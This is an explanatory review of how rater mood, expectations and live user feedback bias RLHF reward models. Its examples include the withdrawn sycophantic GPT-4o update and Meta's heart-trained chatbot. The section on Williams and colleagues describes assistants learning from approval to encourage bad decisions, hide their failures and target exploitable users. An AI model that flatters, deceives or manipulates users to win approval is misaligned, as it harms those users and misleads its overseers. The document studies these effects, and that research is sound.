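If raters punished assistants for admitting limits, the penalty should appear across datasets. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, checked this in three of them: Arena conversations from mid-2024, PRISM, and MultiPref, in which both experts and non-experts judged each pair of answers. A language model decided which answer in a pair showed more of a given trait, or that the trait didn't apply. The researchers then measured how well these decisions matched the human preferences, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. In their version,

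κ = 2p − 1

where p is the share of decisive comparisons won by the answer with more of the trait. If κ is zero, the trait makes no difference and p is 50%. The table converts their results into win rates.

| Trait that one answer showed more | Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty | 41% | 48% | 53% |
| Makes confident statements | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Refuses to answer | 13% | 34% | 59% |

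Raters in all three datasets favoured confident statements, but only Arena voters clearly disliked admissions of limits or uncertainty. MultiPref's annotators slightly preferred such admissions, and also preferred refusals. The first row may be unreliable because its trait was not among the ten for which the researchers compared the language model's decisions with human ones. Confidence was among the ten, but the two people who did the checking agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time.

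Arena voters' apparent dislike of admitted limits may be another effect of refusals. One answer acknowledged limits or uncertainty more than the other in 27% of the Arena comparisons, and one refused more in 7%. If all those refusals also counted as admissions of limits, answers that admitted limits more without refusing more would have won about 51% of the time, and the apparent dislike would disappear. The real overlap is probably smaller, so voters may still have had some dislike of admitted limits in answers that tried to help.

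Pasch found a 10-point penalty for answers with technical disclaimers. Those answers still attempted the task, which suggests that voters penalized the disclaimers themselves. But assistants probably add such disclaimers most often when they lack the information to answer well, so the voters may have been reacting to weaker answers.

Arena's 3-point penalty for falsely claiming to generate images is a counterexample. The true effect may well be zero, because only 7 of the 22 features that Movva and colleagues found in Arena had statistically significant effects, and 11 had larger effects than this one. The case may also be unusual, because voters could see that no image had appeared, whereas someone who doesn't know the capital of Mauritania can't tell whether a confident answer is a bluff.

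## Raters' mood, expectations and wish to teach

A label can depend on the rater's circumstances as well as on features of the answer, such as refusals, compliments and hedges. Suppose a rater compares two answers to someone whose father has died. One gives practical advice about the funeral, and the other begins with several sentences of sympathy. On a calm morning, the rater picks the practical answer. After a week of reading prompts about abuse, the same rater sees the same pair and picks the sympathetic one.

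### Stress and mood

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and put off practical advice. The stress could come from preference work itself, when prompts concern violence or suicide, or carry over from other work, if the same people label disturbing material for safety systems. Raters who work for the same vendor often share rules, schedules and material, so many of them could shift in the same direction.

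In the paper's formula, the Bradley–Terry scores depend on the rater's state, s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ( r(A | s) − r(B | s) )

Here r(A | s) is the score the rater would give answer A in state s. If a calm rater scores the practical and sympathetic answers equally, each has a 50% chance of winning. If strain adds 0.6 to the sympathetic answer's score, its chance rises to about 65%. A reward model learns from a mix of labels from all states. If strained raters supplied 20% of the labels, the sympathetic answer would win 53% of the time overall. The paper uses the same 20% share and 15-point shift as illustrations, not estimates.

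Averaging wouldn't remove such a shift. Shared conditions would also make the data less informative than the same number of independent judgements. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group are mildly correlated. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Stress might affect ratings with or without changing the rater's attitude toward the assistant. A stressed rater might feel unusually grateful for a kind answer, which would be an attitude effect, or might need sympathy more than usual and so find the answer more helpful. The formula covers both cases but can't distinguish them.

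Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with the time they have spent exposed to distressing material. Only companies with records of individual raters could test this. The other four concern the trained models:

- Strong validation should appear mainly in answers about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all in answers to neutral questions.
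- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on distressing prompts.
- Affected models should spend more of an answer validating the user and less of it suggesting what to do.
- When someone hints at suicide, affected models should offer support more often and give fewer formulaic refusals.

If raters merely liked warmth in general, the paper expects that models would become warmer by about the same amount on every topic.

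The paper proposes an audit but reports no measurements of RLHF raters. The audit would give a model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure features such as how early in the answer validation begins. A pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tülu 3, to test whether the measurements work. It couldn't test how stress affects human raters, partly because GPT-4o rated the newly generated answers in that model's preference data. If an audit found the predicted pattern in a commercial model, the cause might instead be the developer's deliberate choice to make the model warm.

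Public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have described repeated exposure to violent material, high workloads and little support. There is much less evidence about people who rank answers, and research on mood has a similar gap. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that assigns labelling tasks partly according to people's mood and fatigue. The paper assumes, without testing it, that each extra point on a ten-point mood scale raises accuracy by 6%. Even if that is right, lower accuracy might only add noise to preference labels.

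### Beliefs about what the assistant can do

Raters may also judge behaviour by what they think the AI is capable of. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who trusts the car's ability may prefer the short road, while one who doubts it may prefer the inland road because a car that learns the cliff road imperfectly could drive off the edge.

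They tested the idea with videos of simulated driving. Some participants first watched the car drive safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if done badly, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

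Participants who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who saw the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would prefer more cautious driving about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

The video also seems to have changed what people believed about the car. GPT-4 rated participants' written comments on its skills as less favourable in the crash group. However, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and analysed only 138, after applying attention checks and removing a few people to make the groups equal. They also used only choices made with extremely high confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels could be weaker.

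Preferring caution from a bad driver may be good teaching, and it isn't a grudge. In a separate simulation, an agent learned from computer-generated preferences to cross a grid with dangerous cliffs. Training generally worked best when the simulated rater was right about the agent's ability. An agent that made no random moves earned an average of 7.9 points when the rater assumed it made none, but 3.5 when the rater assumed it would move at random half the time.

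The driving study didn't test whether people praise an AI for exceeding their expectations or blame it for falling short. Belief would affect ratings differently there, because raters would compare the result with what they had expected instead of predicting what will happen next. For example, a person who expected nonsense might give a thumbs-up to an accurate but clumsy translation, while a second person who expected fluent prose might give it a thumbs-down. The customers in *To Err Is Human(-oid)* who had expected more warmth from a humanoid robot reacted like the second person.

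A rater's expectation, like a general dislike of AI, cancels out when the rater compares two answers, if they expected the same of both. It might not cancel out if the assistant began one answer by promising a complete solution and then failed to provide it.

### Feedback on improvement

People training an animal or a robot often reward progress. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants had to teach the dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward).

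The dog's movements were fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it either walked straight across the forbidden squares, took a safe but unnecessarily long route, or took the best route. In the third round it always took the long route. The table shows the average feedback on the first step of that round.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Feedback on the same step in round three |
|---|---|
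| Bad: crossed the forbidden squares | +9.8 |
| Alright: took the long route | −18.3 |
| Good: took the best route | −10.8 |

The step was identical in all three cases, but people rewarded it when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. A dog that repeated the long route did no worse than before and still received negative feedback, so participants weren't simply comparing the step with previous behaviour. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to progress. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant.

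MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of what the learner would normally do there. The advantage is Q(s, a) minus V(s), so it is positive when an action is better than the learner's usual behaviour. Once the learner takes the good action every time, Q and V are equal and the advantage is zero. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage therefore stops praising the action, even though it is still as good as before.

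A developer who treats such praise as a score for the action can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a user wants answers of about 50 words and the assistant has been writing 600. On the user's ten-point scale, a 600-word answer scores 2, a 250-word answer 5 and a 50-word answer 9. The assistant writes 250 words, and the user presses thumbs-up because the answer is 3 points better than usual. The user is praising the improvement and hopes for still shorter answers, but the developer records the 250-word answer as good, and training reinforces that length. If the assistant had already learned to write 50 words, the 250-word answer would have been 4 points worse than usual, and the user would probably have pressed thumbs-down.

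MacGlashan and colleagues produced a related failure in a real robot. They used TAMER, a learning method that treats human feedback as an estimate of how good an action is. They used many rapid rewards to train the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one small reward, it moved forward. The reward was smaller than the total it had received for staying still, so TAMER lowered its estimate of that action. The researchers set up this case to demonstrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often trainers would run into it.

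Comparing two answers also avoids most of this problem, since both follow the same history. In the example above, a user who saw the 250-word and 50-word answers together would choose the shorter one.

### Rewards as encouragement and instruction

People can also use rewards to motivate a learner or to tell it what to do next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Participants used a mouse to give positive or negative rewards of varying strength. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly, so its later success can't fully explain the bias.

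Some participants said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have wanted to encourage her or felt bad about criticising her. Another explanation they offer is that people may have stopped sending negative messages because Sophie didn't visibly react to them. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, hypothesise that a cute appearance strengthens the bias toward positive feedback. If people rewarded a cute robot more than a less cute one for identical behaviour, their attitude toward the robot would be affecting their feedback.

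Participants could also attach a message to a specific object. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people sometimes rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. An empty bowl or tray sitting there did nothing to help bake the cake, so they were probably telling Sophie to pick it up. The learning algorithm treated the reward as approval of the current situation. In a second paper, also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot to accept guidance, and it learned significantly better.

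*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people use rewards as incentives or as messages. In the first experiment, 39 participants trained 24 virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. After each dog took one step, the participant responded with anything from an electric shock to treats.

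Someone who rewards a dog for every correct step on the way to the house creates a loophole. A dog that wants as many treats as possible can walk along the path, go back through the garden, accept a scolding or two and collect the rewards on the path again, without ever entering the house. A dog that interprets a treat as "that step was right" has no reason to do this. Of the 39 participants, 36 left a loophole of this kind, even though their answers to other questions showed that they thought a dog would like the rewards enough to put up with any punishments along the way. They were apparently using rewards to tell the dog which steps were correct.

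One group of 15 participants mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house, apparently to teach it where it was allowed to walk. A developer who combined the two groups' rewards would be mixing judgments about different things.

Unlike in the cake study, responses showed no overall positive bias, averaging −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each dog appeared only once, so participants had less reason to keep up a dog's motivation. When Ho and colleagues had different participants train a single dog that gradually improved, the rewards shrank over time but were still positive after seven perfect days.

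People can also use blame to communicate. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected harmless punishments that communicated something to work as well as harmful ones. A user who presses thumbs-down after a refusal may therefore be telling the assistant, or its developer, not to refuse such requests. The user can do this without resentment, from the objective stance Strawson described.

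No one has tested whether people who rate chatbot answers teach in these ways. The dogs and the cake-baking robot appeared to learn during the session, and participants in the cake study gave more rewards as training went on, apparently because they saw that their feedback was helping. A chatbot normally doesn't learn from a rating while the rater is watching, which may weaken the urge to coach it. But the workers who produced HH-RLHF could steer the conversation, because it continued from the answer they chose. Some may have chosen an answer for where it would lead.

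### Opinions formed on the spot

Mood and expectations probably have the most influence when a rater has no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no real view. It calls such answers non-attitudes and distinguishes them from constructed preferences, which people form while answering, based on whatever seems important at the time.

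Annotators in the PRISM dataset sometimes scored an identical exchange more than once. One gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. Researchers who examined these scores suggest that this annotator saw the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

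Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 repeated exchanges whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages apply only to exchanges already scored inconsistently, and the classification relied on judgement. PRISM annotators also saw several models' answers together, so the greeting may have received different scores because it appeared beside different answers.

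In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100, rather than stating preferences between answers. According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have given similar averages.

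The measure of inconsistency is open to doubt, however. For each rater and each harm theme, such as privacy, it is

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful rater who gives a mild privacy request 20 and a serious one 90 looks less consistent on that theme than someone who gives both 90. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, so people who rate most requests on a theme as very harmful tend to look consistent. These effects could explain part of the 13-point difference even if everyone's opinions were stable.

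The 18.6% comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted a score above 50 as a verdict of harmful. According to an appendix, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when the simulation used only the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when it used only the less consistent half. Together these make 28 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, which is close to 18.6%. Keeping only the more consistent raters would have changed the verdict for about 11% of requests.

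Another test in the paper gives better evidence of instability. It used three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent but worded differently. People's scores for the two versions differed by no more than 15 points 71% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Inattention could explain some of these differences, but the researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

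Ghafouri and colleagues didn't measure mood or feelings toward an assistant, so their results can't show what caused the unstable ratings. Filtering for consistency also wouldn't remove every attitude effect, because a rater who resents refusals and always marks them down would pass a consistency check.

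## Thumbs, thanks and complaints from users of live products

Most of the raters described so far were paid workers, participants in experiments or visitors to a site for comparing models. People who use an assistant in everyday life also produce feedback, sometimes without meaning to. They are reacting to an assistant that has just helped with their own problem, failed to help or refused, so their gratitude and resentment can enter the data more directly than other raters' can.

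Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula, and the new formula gives the wrong total. The user might press thumbs-down, write "Useless, I said to exclude tax", rephrase the request or close the window. If the formula works, the user might press thumbs-up or write "thank you", but may well just paste it in and leave. Developers can turn any of these reactions into training data.

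### From a reaction to a label

A thumb press is a label, but developers have to interpret other reactions. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treated a user's departure as a sign that the chatbot's last message was probably poor, and also used the length and mood of users' replies. Interpreting departures this way may suit a chatbot built for conversation, but a user who wants help with a spreadsheet also leaves once it works.

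Written replies contain more information than thumbs up or down. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts them into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rewording the request, pointing out an error, explaining how to correct it and asking for missing information. By this definition, "Could you label the y-axis?" is negative feedback, although the user may not be blaming anyone. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a method for adapting a model to one user, makes the weaker assumption that users who give feedback are, on average, trying to get a more satisfying next answer.

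How much feedback researchers find depends heavily on how they define it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) points out that few open datasets of user conversations exist, so researchers often use the same ones. One is WildChat, whose users shared their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT models. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in more than four-fifths of the follow-up messages. In *WILDREWARD* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues used a language model to look for explicit approval or disapproval in 10,000 WildChat follow-ups. About 17% showed disapproval, 1% showed approval and 82% showed neither.

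Both studies found that praise is rare. The people who taught the cake-baking robot gave mostly positive rewards, but they were trying to train it. Chatbot users usually have no reason to comment on an answer that worked.

### Who reacts

Few people use feedback buttons. In Meta's AI chatbot, users can press and hold a message to add a heart, called a Love reaction, but only about 0.1% of messages receive one (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Poor design may discourage some users. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a collaboration with eBay, found that existing feedback tools were often hard to find, unclearly worded and designed with little thought to what users would gain.

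When so few people react, the results depend on which users do. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied with an answer and 100 are annoyed. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the annoyed ones press a button, the developer receives 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. The answer looks unpopular even though most users were satisfied and those who reacted did so honestly.

Resentment could affect the data by influencing who leaves a rating, even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of an answer. If "I won't" makes people angrier than "I can't", refusals on ethical grounds could get more thumbs-down than refusals for inability from users who find both equally unhelpful. No study appears to have measured this.

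Which users react can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones and may over-represent problems. They also suggest that as models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so emotional and personal conversations may make up a growing share of those rated.

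### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that the company had wanted to improve the model's default personality but had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's more detailed follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

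The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

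OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish a test that removed the thumbs signal and kept everything else the same, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the signal caused.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small number who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but mostly in its tone and style, and OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The company decided to release the update based on users' reactions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

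The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

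Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never before used thumbs as an additional reward, and he called including thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI didn't say this was the first time, and in its first account it mentioned thumbs among the signals it uses to teach its models.

The A/B test may also have had the same weakness as the training, because OpenAI counts thumbs in both. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in the test. Neither account shows whether people pressed thumbs-up because they enjoyed the compliments or because agreement had convinced them.

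### Hearts and farewells

Meta has published the kind of measurements that OpenAI's accounts lack. Han and colleagues chose to train on heart reactions partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would receive a heart. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, although users must have left most of the answers they liked without one.

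They then trained three versions of the chatbot, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same and varying the weight on hearts. Real users sent each version at least a million prompts. The researchers measured helpfulness and safety separately on fixed sets of prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
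| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128, but the chatbot's manner clearly changed. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while its answers stayed about the same length. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the greatest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing.

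The farewells came from the training data. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often gave one at the end of a conversation. These hearts are among the clearest signs of gratitude in live feedback. A goodbye doesn't solve a problem, so the user was probably thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation or returning a courtesy, but training rewarded the goodbye itself.

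Some of the added warmth may have been a real improvement. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may reasonably want a warm reply.

The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Removing such examples with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. However, a missing heart is weak evidence of resentment, since a user can accept a refusal calmly without giving it a heart.

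Han and colleagues also tested whether reward models need comparisons at all. They randomly kept one answer from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness data and labelled it good or bad according to whether the worker had preferred it. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. But the workers had seen both answers when they chose, so a general dislike of AI would already have cancelled out. The test therefore doesn't show that ratings from people who saw only one answer are nearly as good.

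### Approval of harmful conversations

Users sometimes approve of conversations that could harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions. Conversations where this risk was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

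Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs also received above-average ratings. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a message it had drafted for them. Many of these users expressed regret, and one comment in the study is "you made me do stupid things". A person who rates a draft before sending it can't yet know how it will turn out, so a draft that gets a thumbs-up could get a thumbs-down after it is sent.

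Users never saw a more challenging answer, so their ratings can't show that they would have liked one less. People who confide in Claude at length may also like it more to begin with.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what repeated training on approval might do, using language models to play the users and supply the ratings. The assistant learned to please these users in harmful ways, such as encouraging bad decisions and hiding its own failures. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, it learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. Additional safety training and filtering by AI judges helped in some cases and backfired in others. The researchers designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback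 but not how often real users give it.

### Sorting replies by satisfaction

Written complaints often include a reason, so a developer can try to separate fair complaints from unfair ones. Peng and colleagues did this for complaints about refusals when they built WildReward, a reward model trained on WildChat. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort each user's next message into one of five classes, given the request and the assistant's answer.

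| Class | Example from the instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral or ambiguous | "Okay, next question." | None |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Clear satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

A polite "thanks" is enough for the top class, so it counts as much as a report that the problem is solved. Some labels reflect the language model's own judgment of the answer rather than the user's reaction. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed the model to choose positive engagement if it judged the answer good, or rejection if it judged it poor.

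Peng and colleagues then corrected the labels in two ways. They reclassified some neutral messages as positive if the same user had praised a nearby answer on a similar subject, which added about 12,310 positive examples. They also had gpt-oss-120b check the complaints for refusals. If the assistant had refused a harmful request, they corrected the label, reasoning that the user's displeasure was unjustified, but this changed only about 572 labels. Dropping the remaining neutral messages left about 186,000 examples.

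The reward model learned to estimate the probability that a user's reaction, y, would be above each level of the scale. Its score for an answer is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If those probabilities are 90%, 60% and 20%, the answer scores 2.7, between error correction and positive engagement.

To see how much the corrections mattered, Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller of their two reward models without them. The table shows how often each version preferred the right answer in a standard test, meaning one that refused a harmful request or helped with a harmless one.

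| Training data | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Both corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the added positive examples | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Neither correction | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the refusal check, the reward model usually favoured the wrong answer to a harmful request. Complaints about justified refusals made up only about 0.3% of the data, but they seem to have led the model to score refusals lower. However, with the check, the model more often favoured refusing harmless requests. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because leaving out the added positive examples, which were chosen without regard to refusals, also changed the results considerably.

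Peng and colleagues didn't check whether users' gratitude was justified, although Liu and colleagues had found reason to doubt it. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena's site. Liu and colleagues read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for fulfilling requests it should have refused. Some used praise to encourage the model to go further, as people used rewards to tell the cake-baking robot what to do next. Under WildReward's rules, a harmful answer that received such thanks would get the highest score.

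The reward model nevertheless did well on several tests. The larger version scored below seven of eight conventional reward models on RewardBench, a general test, but scored highest on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether superficial features such as style mislead a reward model. It got 69.7%, and the next best got 62.8%. Peng and colleagues attribute this lead to users' complaints about long but incorrect answers, though the reward models were also built on different language models, which could account for some of the gap.

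Reward models trained on the same amount of data did better when the feedback came from ten times as many users. This may be because a few people's tempers and habits have less influence in a larger group. Training a version of Llama 3.1 with WildReward raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. The largest gains were on two tests scored by another language model, so they don't show that people would be more satisfied.

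### What complaints contain

Refusals seem to cause few of the complaints in these conversations, despite the heavy penalty they receive in paired votes. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat. The share was about the same whether users went on to complain, praise the answer or do neither. But some users may quit after a refusal, which leaves no reply to count. The researchers also used a language model to find the feedback, and it detected only about 36% of the feedback in the conversations they had labelled fully by hand.

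Researchers disagree about how useful complaints are for training. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two small models on the results. Using the complaints improved scores on short questions in three of four comparisons, but lowered them on longer, harder questions in all four. A simpler method, which encouraged answers that drew praise and discouraged those that drew complaints, helped one model and lowered the other's score on the harder questions.

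Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are useful and that AI judges overlook the benefit. They had two models revise answers from real conversations. The larger model addressed the user's complaint 89% of the time when given the complaint and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the rates were 53% and 26%. When only the revision based on the complaint addressed it, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

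These figures are approximate because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a revision had dealt with the complaint. Agreement was much better in a second test, in which the researchers planted the errors themselves. Feedback again raised both models' success rates, from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one.

A sincere, specific complaint can still be a poor guide to what other users want. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been good for anyone else. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints in the real conversations they studied should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

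Methods like *UPSHIFT* avoid this problem by using a person's follow-ups to adjust only the answers that person gets. They would also keep one user's resentment of refusals from affecting other people's assistants, but that user's own assistant might still learn to refuse too little.

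## How a small bias in the labels grows in training

Most of the leanings researchers have found in preference labels are modest. For example, when two answers in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena differed in how much they agreed with the user, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, and some of that preference was justified. But an assistant trained on such labels can still become much too agreeable, because training favours whatever scores higher, even when raters prefer it by only a small majority.

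### How a reward model learns an attitude

Raters' choices depend on the merit gap between two answers, m(A) − m(B), plus the attitude gap, a(A) − a(B). A Bradley–Terry reward model predicts the same choices from a single difference in scores, r(A) − r(B). With enough labels and a flexible enough model, training makes the predicted share of votes equal the real one. Because every difference gives a different share, the two can match only if

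r(A) − r(B) = [m(A) − m(B)] + [a(A) − a(B)]

The reward model therefore learns the whole attitude gap as if it were a difference in quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make the more general point that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, so we can't tell from the data whether a feature contributes to quality or is merely correlated with it.

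Raters have to share an attitude for it to bias the reward model. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one contains a compliment. If half the raters like the compliment and add 0.4 to that answer's score, while the other half dislike it and subtract 0.4, the first group chooses the flattering answer 60% of the time and the second group 40%. The combined votes split evenly, so the reward model learns no gap between the answers. If all the raters like the compliment, they choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, and the reward model learns the full gap of 0.4.

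The attitude also has to correlate with something visible in the text. If tired raters tend to reject answers containing "I won't", the reward model can learn to give lower scores to answers with those words, including answers no rater has seen. If they instead tend to click the answer on the left and the interface shuffles the answers, nothing in the wording predicts those clicks, and they cancel out.

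### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for comments on a poem, and the assistant can give either plain comments or equally good comments that open with a compliment. If raters choose the flattering version 55% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

In the next stage, training looks for the assistant with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. The strength of the penalty is a number, β. For the ideal solution, there is an exact formula:

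P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(r(answer)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.20/β). If the assistant flattered 20% of the time before training, the odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4, which raises the odds to 1.86 and the rate of flattery to 65%. With β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 55 and the assistant flatters 93% of the time, even though raters chose the plain answer in 45% of comparisons.

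The table repeats the calculation for other leanings, always starting from 20%.

| Raters choosing the flattering answer | Reward gap | Flattery after training, β = 0.1 | Flattery after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 27% | 36% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 45% | 73% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 94% | 99.9% |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same formula to trace how their hypothesised effect of rater stress might spread. The 53% row matches one of their illustrations.

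A strong penalty almost removes the effect. With β = 1, a 55% leaning raises flattery only from 20% to 23%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the ideal assistant always gives the highest-scoring answer. A 51% majority would then have the same result as a unanimous vote.

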